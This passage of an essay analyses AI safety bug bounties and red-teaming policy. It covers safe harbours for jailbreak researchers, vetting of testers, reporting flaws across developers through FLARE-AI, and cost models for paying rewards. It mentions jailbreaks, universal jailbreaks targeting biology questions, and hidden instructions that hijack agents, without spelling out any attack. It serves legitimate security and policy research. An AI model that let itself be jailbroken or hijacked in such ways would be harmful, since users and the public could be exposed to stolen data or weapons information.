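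The case for keeping everything else secret is much weaker. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning that a programme received 40 reports, paid for three and fixed those within a fortnight. Anthropic and OpenAI both use confidentiality agreements, but Anthropic has published contest results while OpenAI's prize announcements give none, so the agreements can't explain the difference.

The questions used to test jailbreaks aren't always secret. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, Anthropic's public form for universal jailbreaks included a specific question about biological weapons that a successful submission had to get the model to answer.

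The same essay criticizes OpenAI's safety bounty for not showing outsiders which reports it has accepted or rejected, or why. The essay recommends that developers publish real examples of both, along with the rewards, so that testers waste less time on findings that won't qualify. The criticism is fair, though it is one person's view.

For each report, a developer could publish the type of problem, the model, the decision, the reward and the date of any fix, but should not publish the full text, because even a rejected report may contain a working attack. Testers could then see roughly what qualifies, and outsiders could compare programmes. The essay also suggests that developers study whether their bounties help, since the benefit may be negligible.

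### What a researcher risks without legal protection

Confidentiality matters only to people who have already decided to test a model, and others may be too worried about the consequences to start. The terms of service of most large AI products forbid attempts to get around their safeguards, so even the pharmacy customer with the play may have broken the rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these terms deter honest researchers as well as criminals. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and Midjourney had suspended the most.

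"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, who published evidence with Gary Marcus that Midjourney's software reproduced copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult when a company also blocks the old credit card and email address.

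The legal risks come mainly from two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical protections on copyrighted material. It is unclear how either applies to a jailbreak. But when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Midjourney warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money".

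Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, go further and say that companies implicitly threaten to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws. That may be too strong as a general claim. The longer paper acknowledges that OpenAI often enforced its terms loosely, and its account of researchers' fears comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Those discussions left out people who had given up on such research, so they don't measure how many researchers are deterred. Still, a researcher whose other projects depend on the same account has good reason to be cautious, even if suspensions are rare.

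### What a safe harbour can promise

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, report or ban a researcher who tests in good faith and follows the rules. Under the 2024 proposal, developers would make two separate promises, because a company that doesn't sue someone can still close their account. The table shows what the promises would cover and what risks would remain.

| Risk | What the developer would promise | What could still happen |
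|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit by the developer | No legal action over research within the rules | A dispute over whether the researcher followed them |
| Breach of the terms of service | A waiver for the purpose of the research | A breach of another company's terms |
| Account suspension | Reasonable efforts to avoid it, an appeal and reinstatement | An automatic suspension before anyone reviews the case |
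| Lawsuit by somebody else | A public statement that the research was in good faith | The lawsuit going ahead |
| Criminal charge | Nothing binding | Prosecution |

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. That period restricts them much less than a permanent confidentiality agreement would.

Anthropic reserves the right to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider this unacceptable, because the researcher who most needs protection may be the one whose finding embarrassed the company. They would let the courts decide if necessary, and have outsiders review appeals against suspensions.

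One objection to the proposal is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Protection would depend on what people do, however, so anyone who misuses a finding or fails to report it would lose protection. This works fairly well for lawsuits, since a court can look back at the whole episode, but less well for decisions about accounts. If someone gets detailed instructions for a pathogen out of a model, the developer has to decide within minutes whether to block that person's account, and a report a week later doesn't undo a week's access to the instructions. A developer could reasonably suspend the account first, provided that a person reviews any appeal quickly.

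OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought the wording was still ambiguous.

### How common the protection is

In the Edinburgh survey, Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour section in 67% of the policies that mention AI (roughly 32 of 48) and 18% of the others (roughly 22 of 120), so only about a fifth of all 264 vendors had one. Vendors may not have written those sections for AI research, since policies that mention AI were more complete in nearly every respect. The researchers also counted the sections without testing whether they protected someone who tries a jailbreak.

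Many safe harbour policies probably don't cover model safety findings. IBM (2025) protects good-faith testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which would cover a customer who opened someone else's conversation but perhaps not one who got around a model's safeguards by writing a play. Anthropic's safe harbour applies to research under its disclosure policy, which excludes adversarial testing of its models. Reports must also be unconditional to qualify for that safe harbour, so a researcher can't offer to explain a flaw in exchange for permission to publish it.

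Longpre and others returned to the subject in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which discusses how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI. Piao and colleagues summarise such proposals as calls for standard reports, legal protection and a way to pass reports along the chain of companies behind a product. The Longpre paper influenced the FLARE-AI reporting form and a new safe harbour from HackerOne.

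HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January for companies that run programmes on its platform. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if someone else brings a claim. These commitments cover most of the legal part of the 2024 proposal. HackerOne doesn't list a right to appeal an account suspension among them, although the exemptions might help a researcher who is suspended.

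The new clause mostly favours researchers. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for companies and researchers, explains that protection should apply even before someone submits a report, that companies shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith, and that they can't withdraw protection retroactively. But companies have to opt in to the AI clause, while the older one for security research is on by default for new programmes. Adopting the AI clause also doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company can promise not to sue someone over a jailbreak and still refuse to pay for it.

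When Anthropic closed its unpaid programme on HackerOne in May 2026, the programme's record showed the security clause switched on and no setting for the AI clause. Just before the closure, under the company's own text, only Anthropic could still decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, contrary to HackerOne's advice. A researcher who read both the security clause and the company's text would have had trouble knowing which applied.

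No company can promise what prosecutors will do. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would not bring charges over good-faith security research, but Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The legal risk is greatest with sexual images of children, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. A researcher who suspects that an image generator will produce them can't rely on a company's safe harbour when testing it.

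The HackerOne clause also applies only to AI systems that the company adopting it owns or controls. If the pharmacy adopted it, the pharmacy would promise not to sue its customer, but that promise would not bind the company that supplies the chatbot's model.

### Access as a form of payment

Developers can also reward researchers with access to their systems. Anthropic, for example, gives its testers free model access, which they may use only for authorised testing. If a month of attacks would otherwise cost the freelance tester $500 in usage fees, free access saves her that amount. Permission to send the attacks may be worth more to her, because sending the same messages from an ordinary account could get that account suspended.

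Early access is another benefit. In Anthropic's May 2025 round, testers attacked safeguards that the company had not yet deployed publicly. A researcher can learn a lot from seeing a defence before its release, and the developer can repair it before users depend on it. But the confidentiality agreement limits how much of what she learns she can use in her published work.

Some companies subsidise research with credits for using their models. Credits suit academics who want to choose their own questions and publish the answers, but they don't provide an income. They also don't provide the deeper access that some research needs. Longpre and colleagues write that researchers often want a version of the model from before its safety training, the probabilities behind its answers, and a copy that doesn't change during a study. With an ordinary account, a researcher may not be able to tell whether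 the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

Access also gives the developer influence over the researcher, because the company can withdraw it at any time, while a researcher keeps any cash she has been paid. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers might choose harmless examples over offensive or dangerous ones because they are unsure how companies will react. In a talk about the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker said some also worry about their chances of being hired by the company.

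### Whom vetting excludes

Developers have good reasons to vet people who test safeguards against biological weapons. A tester who gets past the safeguards may see dangerous instructions, and someone has to read every application and report. But the usual vetting requirements exclude people who could find serious flaws.

OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme for their name, affiliation and experience, and they must already have a ChatGPT account. This favours established researchers over self-taught testers and makes it hard to take part anonymously. The Melbourne lawyer who became the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform might have had little relevant experience to list when he started. Anthropic turned away about half of the applicants in its 2024 round.

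Nationality and residence can also affect who reports. Piao and colleagues found restrictions on participants in 38% of the policies that mention AI and 28% of those that don't, often because of export controls or other legal conditions. Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes people who live in countries under US sanctions. The company may have little choice, but a flaw that appears mainly in a language spoken in one of those countries could go unreported.

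Personal connections may also help researchers gain access. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programmes, and people without such contacts sometimes received no reply. They think a backlog of applications partly explains this. OpenAI also runs a network of outside testers and decides whom to call on for each project. CyberScoop reports that some members may work only five to ten hours a year, so being accepted doesn't guarantee much work.

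The Effective Altruism Forum essay proposes a trial stage to judge people without a track record by their work. Applicants would attack a test system that holds no sensitive information and explain their strategy, and a language model might grade their attempts. An AI-written strategy could fool such a grader, so staff would still need to check the best applications.

The 2024 proposal would let universities, non-profits and government bodies approve researchers. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Each organisation would get its own access keys and answer for any misuse, which would spare the developer much of the checking and make favouritism harder. This would help the doctoral student a great deal, but the freelance tester might now need a university's approval instead of a company's. A developer could also still choose only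 friendly partners.

### When a flaw affects several developers

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on others, but no company is responsible for paying for the whole finding. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven developers that July. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, Google excluded jailbreaks, Meta paid only for privacy and security issues, and DeepSeek had no bounty. Someone whose jailbreak worked on all four companies' models could, at best, have been paid by Anthropic and thanked by the other three.

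OpenAI and Anthropic now both run permanent bounties for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak that got both companies' models to answer the programmes' biology questions could in principle earn up to $85,000, but the confidentiality agreements make it harder to claim both rewards. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak outside its programme without consent, so a tester who submits it there first may need permission before telling OpenAI. She might argue that her test on OpenAI's model is a separate finding, but few people would want to risk a legal dispute over it.

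Anthropic lets researchers share ordinary security flaws much more freely than jailbreaks. In its disclosure policy, it asks them to send a separate report to every affected company and promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other services. Extending that promise to jailbreaks would make sense, since telling another developer in confidence doesn't help attackers.

Developers could also share reports with each other. Shortly before Anthropic's unpaid programme closed, its rules allowed the company to share details of a report with others to fix the problem. But in their work on FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. If they did, the finder could go unrewarded at the second company, which might treat her report as a duplicate or not know whom to credit.

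FLARE-AI leaves reporters to share their reports themselves. Its form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The answers to the first two determine which questions appear next. If the flaw involves sexual images of children, the form doesn't accept a report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because submitting the evidence could itself be illegal.

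The reporter then names the affected systems and describes the flaw. FLARE-AI uses these answers to suggest which developers, security agencies and incident databases should receive the report. The reporter chooses among dozens of possible recipients, and FLARE-AI sends the report to their official email addresses or directly into their systems. The format lets a recipient's software sort the report automatically. Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves, and by default FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

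The team developed the form with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, and several of the organisations consulted have agreed to connect their systems to it. It should save time for someone whose jailbreak works on five models. It is less useful for the pharmacy customer, because the team leave to future work any flaws that pass from a model into other companies' products.

FLARE-AI also leaves payment and credit to the recipients of each report. Anthropic requires people to wait for written notice before disclosing a security flaw to third parties or the public, so someone who hopes for a bounty may send the report to one developer and leave out the public databases, even if other companies' users are at risk.

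## At what scale does paying make sense?

A company that runs a bounty has to pay rewards, and its staff have to vet testers, read reports and fix the flaws they confirm. A small company may find this work harder than paying the rewards. A rough calculation can show whether the findings are likely to justify the money and staff time.

### A simple cost model

The cost of a bounty over a year is:

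yearly cost = payouts + platform fees + triage hours × hourly wage

The benefit over the same year is:

yearly benefit = extra valid findings × chance of misuse × harm avoided

| Term | Meaning | Can an AI developer estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Payouts | Rewarded findings × average reward | Yes, after a short trial |
| Platform fees | What a company such as HackerOne charges | Yes, from a quote |
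| Triage hours × wage | Staff time spent on all reports, including invalid ones | Yes, from a few weeks of records |
| Extra valid findings | Findings that nobody would have reported without the money | Partly, by comparison with an unpaid period |
| Chance of misuse | Chance that somebody would have misused the flaw before the developer learned of it another way | Roughly for attacks on agents, hardly at all for weapons |
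| Harm avoided | Damage from the misuse × the share of it that a fix prevents | Within a wide range for stolen data, not for rare catastrophes |

A developer can therefore budget for a bounty fairly well but can only guess at its benefit. The estimated benefit is the product of three terms, so if each could be three times too high, the estimate could be 27 times too high.

The last term is zero if nobody fixes the flaw. For a jailbreak it may be small even after a fix, because other phrasings still work.

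### What bounties have cost software companies

Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, compared the cost of a bounty programme with that of hiring engineers. They used data from December 2018 and January 2019 on 212 HackerOne programmes, all for ordinary software. The average programme cost $230 a day, or $83,950 a year. It was expected to receive 156 valid reports a year, about 13 of them critical, at roughly $540 per valid report.

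Hiring one more software engineer cost $65,133 in the first year, based on an average London salary plus recruitment costs. An average bounty program cost more than one extra engineer but less than two. Walshe and Simpson had no figures for how many flaws an engineer would find or prevent, which they acknowledge limits the comparison. An engineer can also fix flaws, which a bounty hunter usually can't.

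The cost figures for each programme come from HackerOne's public directory and include no separate allowance for the staff who read the reports. If 15% of reports were valid, as at curl in its better years, 156 valid reports would mean 1,040 in all. Reading them would cost another $78,000 at a wage of $50 an hour and 1.5 person-hours a report, the lowest estimate of curl's triage time. That would bring the total to about $162,000, more than the cost of two engineers.

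The average is also a poor guide for any one company. Many programmes cost $250 a day or less, but the one run by the internet company Oath cost almost $1 million a year. Walshe and Simpson also give average payouts by severity, from $225 for a low-severity flaw to $7,924 for a critical one. At those rates, 156 reports a year with the typical mix of severities would cost about $236,000, nearly three times the stated average cost. The payout figures come from reports that companies chose to disclose, and those companies may have paid more than most. A company that budgets from such averages could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

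### A ten-person firm

Suppose a ten-person firm built the pharmacy's chatbot on another company's model. The numbers in this example and the next two are invented, except for the 5% and 15% validity rates for public bounties, which are curl's. Each report takes three staff hours at $100 an hour, or $300. Without a published price, 20% of reports are valid, because people have less reason to send guesses.

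| Arrangement | Reports | Valid findings | Rewards and fees | Staff time | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit only | 15 | 3 | $0 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Discretionary rewards | 20 | 4 | $1,000 | $6,000 | $7,000 |
| Credit plus a private prize | 25 | 6 | $14,000 | $7,500 | $21,500 |
| Public tiered bounty, 5% valid | 160 | 8 | $9,000 | $48,000 | $57,000 |

Suppose also that somebody would otherwise have misused one flaw in ten, and that the firm can prevent only half the damage because it can change its own filters and instructions but can't retrain the model. Each finding is then worth, on average, 5% of the damage that a misuse would cause.

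The public bounty brings two more findings than the private prize but costs $35,500 more, so it is the better choice only if a misuse would cause at least $355,000 of damage. A leaked conversation would rarely cause that much damage, though advice that led to an overdose could. For most flaws, the firm should offer credit and perhaps an occasional gift.

Most of the public bounty's cost is staff time. Reading 160 reports would take one employee 480 hours, or twelve weeks of full-time work, and a firm of this size may have nobody to spare for that long.

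### A developer that releases its weights

The second developer has a few hundred staff and publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. It can fix the next version but not the copies people already have. Suppose a fix prevents 80% of the damage if the developer makes it before release, but only 20% if it makes it after. If the chance of misuse is again 10%, a finding before release is worth four times as much as one after.

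This developer should therefore spend its money before release. A private pre-release prize that costs $100,000 in total and produces 15 findings pays for itself if each misuse would cause about $83,000 of damage. After release, even small discretionary rewards pay for themselves only if each misuse would cause more damage than that.

Microsoft once used a bounty to get reports earlier. In *Katie Moussouris on Bug Bounties* (Wittes, Moussouris and Patja, 2024), Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bounties, explains that researchers used to find flaws in test versions of its browser but wait until the final release to report them. They wanted credit in a security bulletin, and Microsoft didn't publish bulletins about test versions. When Microsoft offered money at the start of the test period, the same researchers began reporting flaws while they were still easy to fix. A developer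 with open weights could also use a bounty to get reports earlier, even if it attracted no new researchers.

### A frontier laboratory

The third developer serves many millions of users, and its agents can read users' email and spend their money. Suppose 20% of flaws in these agents would be misused if left unfixed, and a fix prevents 80% of the damage. The table gives the assumed findings and costs for this developer and for the developer with open weights.

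| Arrangement | Open-weights developer | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Credit only | 8 findings for $12,000 | 40 findings for $60,000 |
| Discretionary rewards | 12 for $24,000 | 50 for $125,000 |
| Public tiered bounty, 5% valid | 20 for $160,000 | 100 for $900,000 |
| Private prize, in addition to any of these | 15 for $100,000 | 2 universal jailbreaks for $250,000 |

The discretionary rewards average $500 at the open-weights developer and $1,000 at the laboratory. The public bounties average $1,000 and $2,000 respectively, with platform fees of $20,000 and $100,000.

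The laboratory's public bounty is worthwhile if misuse of an agent flaw would cause at least about $97,000 of damage. One hidden instruction that worked on thousands of users could easily cause that much. Large companies can also afford far bigger programmes. Google paid $17 million to more than 700 people in 2025, according to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical study in *Management Science*.

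### Where the answer changes

The next table shows how much damage misuse of a flaw would have to cause for each arrangement to be worth its extra cost. Credit is enough if the damage is below the lowest figure in a row.

| Developer and validity rate of public bounty | Discretionary rewards | Private prize | Public tiered bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-person firm, 5% | $50,000 | $145,000 | $355,000 |
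| Ten-person firm, 15% | $50,000 | Never the best choice | $90,000 |
| Open-weights developer, 5% | $150,000 | $83,000, before release | $850,000 |
| Open-weights developer, 15% | $150,000 | $83,000, before release | $350,000 |
| Frontier laboratory, agent flaws, 5% | $41,000 | – | $97,000 |
| Frontier laboratory, agent flaws, 15% | $41,000 | – | $47,000 |

Raising the validity rate from 5% to 15% makes a public bounty so much cheaper for the ten-person firm that it no longer has any reason to choose a private prize. A firm that can test reports automatically, or whose platform filters them well, should therefore consider a public bounty much sooner than a firm that reads everything by hand.

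Better reports help the open-weights developer much less. Even if 15% of reports are valid, a public bounty after release is justified only if a misuse would cause at least $350,000 of damage, because the fix reaches so few copies of the model.

The laboratory's private prize doesn't fit in the table because it deals with rare catastrophes. Suppose a fix halves the danger from each universal jailbreak, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that somebody would have used the jailbreak to build a biological weapon. The $250,000 prize then pays for itself if such an attack would cause at least $5 billion of damage. If the chance is one in a million, the damage would have to reach $500 billion. A severe pandemic could cost more than either amount and a small attack far less than both, and nobody has the data to choose between the two probabilities. The best argument for the prize is that $250,000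 is a small sum for a frontier developer and the possible harm is enormous.

### When the finder might be an attacker

These calculations treat everybody who finds a flaw alike. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* adds the possibility that some of them would otherwise attack. In its model, a firm and several types of hacker race to find a single flaw, and each one's chance of finding it first is:

chance = own effort ÷ (everybody's effort + difficulty of finding the flaw)

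The firm announces a single reward for all hackers, and then everyone decides how hard to search. A hacker who finds the flaw reports it if the reward is at least as large as the gain from exploiting the flaw. The firm repairs a reported flaw immediately and at no cost. Both sides know how much the hackers could gain and how good each side is at searching.

The reward divides the hackers into three groups. Some search for flaws only because of the reward, since they would gain too little from an attack. Others would have attacked but now report the flaw instead. A third group can gain so much from an attack that no sensible reward would persuade them to report the flaw.

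Under these assumptions, a bounty is worthwhile if the firm is much worse than outsiders at finding flaws, or if enough would-be attackers are willing to switch to reporting them. The second condition can justify a bounty even for a firm with excellent testers of its own. The study suggests this is why Google and Meta run bounties while Oracle has criticised them. Oracle sells specialised business software that few casual hackers can use, and the people who know it well may have more to gain from an attack than from reporting flaws.

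A larger crowd can make a bounty less attractive, because the firm also pays people who would never have attacked it. Suppose an attack costs the firm $50,000 and a $6,000 reward is enough to make a would-be attacker report a flaw. If ten people each report a flaw and two of them would otherwise have attacked, the firm pays $60,000 to prevent $100,000 of losses. If ten more harmless people each report another flaw, it pays $120,000 to prevent the same losses. This example leaves out the benefit of harmless testers finding flaws before attackers do.

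The full model has some less obvious results. A bounty always improves security, although the firm searches less itself and the most determined attackers may respond by trying harder. A safe harbour can cost the firm money if attackers can claim its protection as easily as honest testers can. Asking testers to identify their traffic, as Amazon does, would reduce that risk. Penalties for duplicate reports can also backfire, because testers then spend time checking their findings instead of searching. Sorting reports more cheaply nearly always helps the firm, unless the sorting system itself is expensive.

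The model fits attacks on AI agents fairly well, since a thief could profit from a hijacked agent but might prefer a reward. It fits jailbreaks less well, because several people can find and use the same jailbreak, and the developer may not be able to fix it immediately or cheaply. No reward will tempt a terrorist who wants a weapon, so a bounty can help against one only if somebody else finds the jailbreak first and the developer manages to close it.

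### Fixing what arrives

A bounty also achieves little if the company can't keep up with repairs. Moussouris, who now runs Luta Security, which advises companies on handling reports, thinks this happens often. In 2021, the audio app Clubhouse had about ten million users, $100 million from investors and a bug bounty, but five employees and no security team. She found by accident that she could keep listening and speaking in a conversation without appearing on anybody's screen.

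It took her weeks to reach the right person, who turned out to be one of the founders. After she published the flaw, other users told her that they had reported it up to a year earlier and that the company had ignored them. Paying them sooner wouldn't have helped, because there was nobody to deal with their reports.

Larger companies can have the same problem. Zoom was already using two bounty platforms before the pandemic and couldn't keep up with the valid reports. Reports increased further when use of Zoom suddenly grew. Moussouris told Wittes and colleagues that her firm helped cut the backlog by 40% in about ten weeks. She sells this kind of help, so she has an interest in telling companies that they aren't ready. But a new programme can bring a rush of work. Walshe and Simpson found that the delivery company Postmates paid for 75 vulnerabilities in the first week of its programme.

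Moussouris advises companies to do some work before launching a bounty. According to TechTarget's *Moussouris*, a company should first audit its own systems and remove the flaws that are easy to find, then build a process for handling reports and use each one to prevent similar flaws. Her slides, *Security Should Be Smarter Not Harder*, allowed a month for the audit and two quarters for the process. They also advised against using a bounty to get a company's first outside reports, "unless you are teeny tiny". By 2024 she was worried about extremely small companies using bounties in place of a security team, so relying on that exception seems risky.

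An AI developer can check whether it is ready to pay for findings by running an unpaid inbox. If five valid findings arrive each week and the team can handle two, the backlog will grow by about 150 a year. Hiring an engineer or funding a better filter would then do more good than paying reporters. Once the team can keep up, it can add rewards for the kinds of flaw it most wants reported.

### Can rewards outbid jobs?

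Moussouris also thinks very large rewards can draw people away from defensive work. In Techgoondu's *uncover the vulnerability and exploit internally dont rely on bug bounties* (2019), she argues that a company offering outsiders $1 million for a flaw sends the wrong signal to the salaried engineers it employs to prevent such flaws, who could leave to hunt for the reward. BizTech's *Bug Bounties Aren't Always the Best Solution for Software Vulnerabilities* (2015) describes a similar concern that few people would be left at software companies to fix flaws.

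It seems unlikely that many people will live on bounties. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) compares doing so to leaving a job to play poker, because a small group earns most of the money. Moussouris says in Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software* that most of the few people who can find the most valuable flaws would prefer a good contract or a full-time job. An engineer with a 5% chance of winning $1 million each year would average $50,000 a year but earn nothing in most years.

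The risk is even smaller for today's AI prizes, which are far below $1 million and in some cases go only to the first finder. CyberScoop reports a contrary argument that smaller bounties create worse incentives than larger ones, particularly in lower-wage countries such as India and China. A $500 reward may be worth much more to an engineer in Bangalore than to one in California.

Resentment is a more likely problem than resignations. Moussouris warns in her slides that morale suffers if a company consistently pays outsiders more than its own staff and does nothing about the staff's workload.

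### Contracted testers and automated tests

A company can also hire the people who would otherwise compete for its rewards. When Walshe and Simpson collected their data, the top 100 HackerOne users had submitted 40,690 of the platform's roughly 72,000 reports, and the top five had submitted almost 10%. If a small group submits most of the reports, a contract with one of them might bring most of the benefit without hundreds of weak reports from everybody else.

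Contracted testers cost more per hour than bounty participants. Anthropic's 2024 private bounty round paid about $92,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of attacks. At an assumed $150 an hour, the same money would buy about 610 hours of professional work. But the professionals would test whatever the developer asked them to, record what they tried, and be paid even if they found nothing. Their records would show the developer how thorough the search had been, which it can only estimate when a bounty goes unclaimed.

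A bounty attracts a wider range of testers than the developer's own staff, and they don't depend on the developer for a salary. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that published a report on AI safety bounties in 2023, considers these the main advantages of bounties over testing by employees. But a wider range of testers doesn't guarantee new findings, and OpenAI's ChatGPT contest seems to have produced few.

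Automated tests are the cheapest way to find variations on known attacks, and a developer can rerun them on every new version. Outside testers use automation too. XBow, an automated testing service, topped a bug bounty leaderboard by concentrating on flaws that were relatively easy to find, according to Computer Weekly. A company that pays for such flaws could probably find them itself. If it ran automated tests first, there would be fewer easy flaws to reward. It could then assign contractors to test for the problems it already worries about and offer a bounty for those it hasn't anticipated.

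*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* suggests that bounties will remain useful even to firms with powerful AI tools for finding bugs, especially where the main benefit is getting attackers to report bugs instead of exploiting them. Firms with better tools will also still need to repair the bugs they find, and Moussouris points out that AI finds a bug much more easily than it writes and tests a patch.

### When somebody else pays

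A developer may decline to pay for a finding even when its benefit to society would far exceed its price. If a model helps someone make a weapon, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. If the ten-person firm bore only a tenth of the damage from a misuse, it would choose a public bounty only when the total damage exceeded $3.55 million, ten times the earlier figure. For damage between those two figures, the bounty would benefit society but lose the firm money.

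Rethink Priorities makes this argument for philanthropic or government funding, and puts a price on three kinds of trial.

| Trial | Prizes and other expenses | Staff time | Largest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent body pays for dangerous abilities that professional evaluators have missed | $500,000 | 4 months | $1 million |
| A developer's panel judges an open contest | $50,000 | 1 to 1.5 months | $10,000 |
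| Vetted testers spend a week on a private system | $260,000 | 4 to 6 months | $100,000 |

Staff time is given as ranges because the organisation's totals differ from its breakdowns. The organisation preferred the first trial, because precise criteria and large prizes should attract skilled people, and it expected nobody to win the top prize. But it thought AI bounties would be less successful than security bounties, since AI flaws are harder to fix and companies have less to gain from paying for them. It also thought bounties might become too dangerous as models improved, and recommended reviewing the risk every year.

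Governments already pay for some security bounties. The European Union has sponsored them for open-source software since 2017. The Pentagon's first programme identified 138 vulnerabilities in 21 days, according to O'Reilly's *Katie Moussouris on procuring and processing bug reports*. Rethink Priorities puts the cost at about $75,000, or roughly $540 per vulnerability. But the Pentagon was paying for reports of flaws in its own systems and could order the repairs.

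The United States' defence act for the 2024 financial year also required the Pentagon to develop a bug bounty programme for the foundation models it was building into its operations, but only for security vulnerabilities. Klyman and colleagues drafted an amendment that would add "unsafe model behaviors". The broader programme would make sense for a government that uses the models, because it would learn about failures that might affect its own work and could demand changes as a customer.

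A subsidy suits some developers better than others. In the Management Science model, it leads a firm to offer larger rewards but test less itself. That is good for society if outsiders are better at finding flaws, as they may be for the ten-person firm. For a firm with very capable testers, such as a frontier laboratory, penalties for breaches work better in the model because they encourage the firm to keep looking for flaws itself. To apply such penalties to jailbreaks, a regulator would first have to decide what counts as a breach.

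An outside funder also needs the developer's help. Without it, testers could lose their accounts, and the developer might leave the flaws unfixed. Rethink Priorities therefore recommends seeking the developer's consent and running a bounty without it only if the developer refuses for reasons other than safety. A funder could also choose to fund a bounty only if the developer agrees to answer every valid report by a fixed date.
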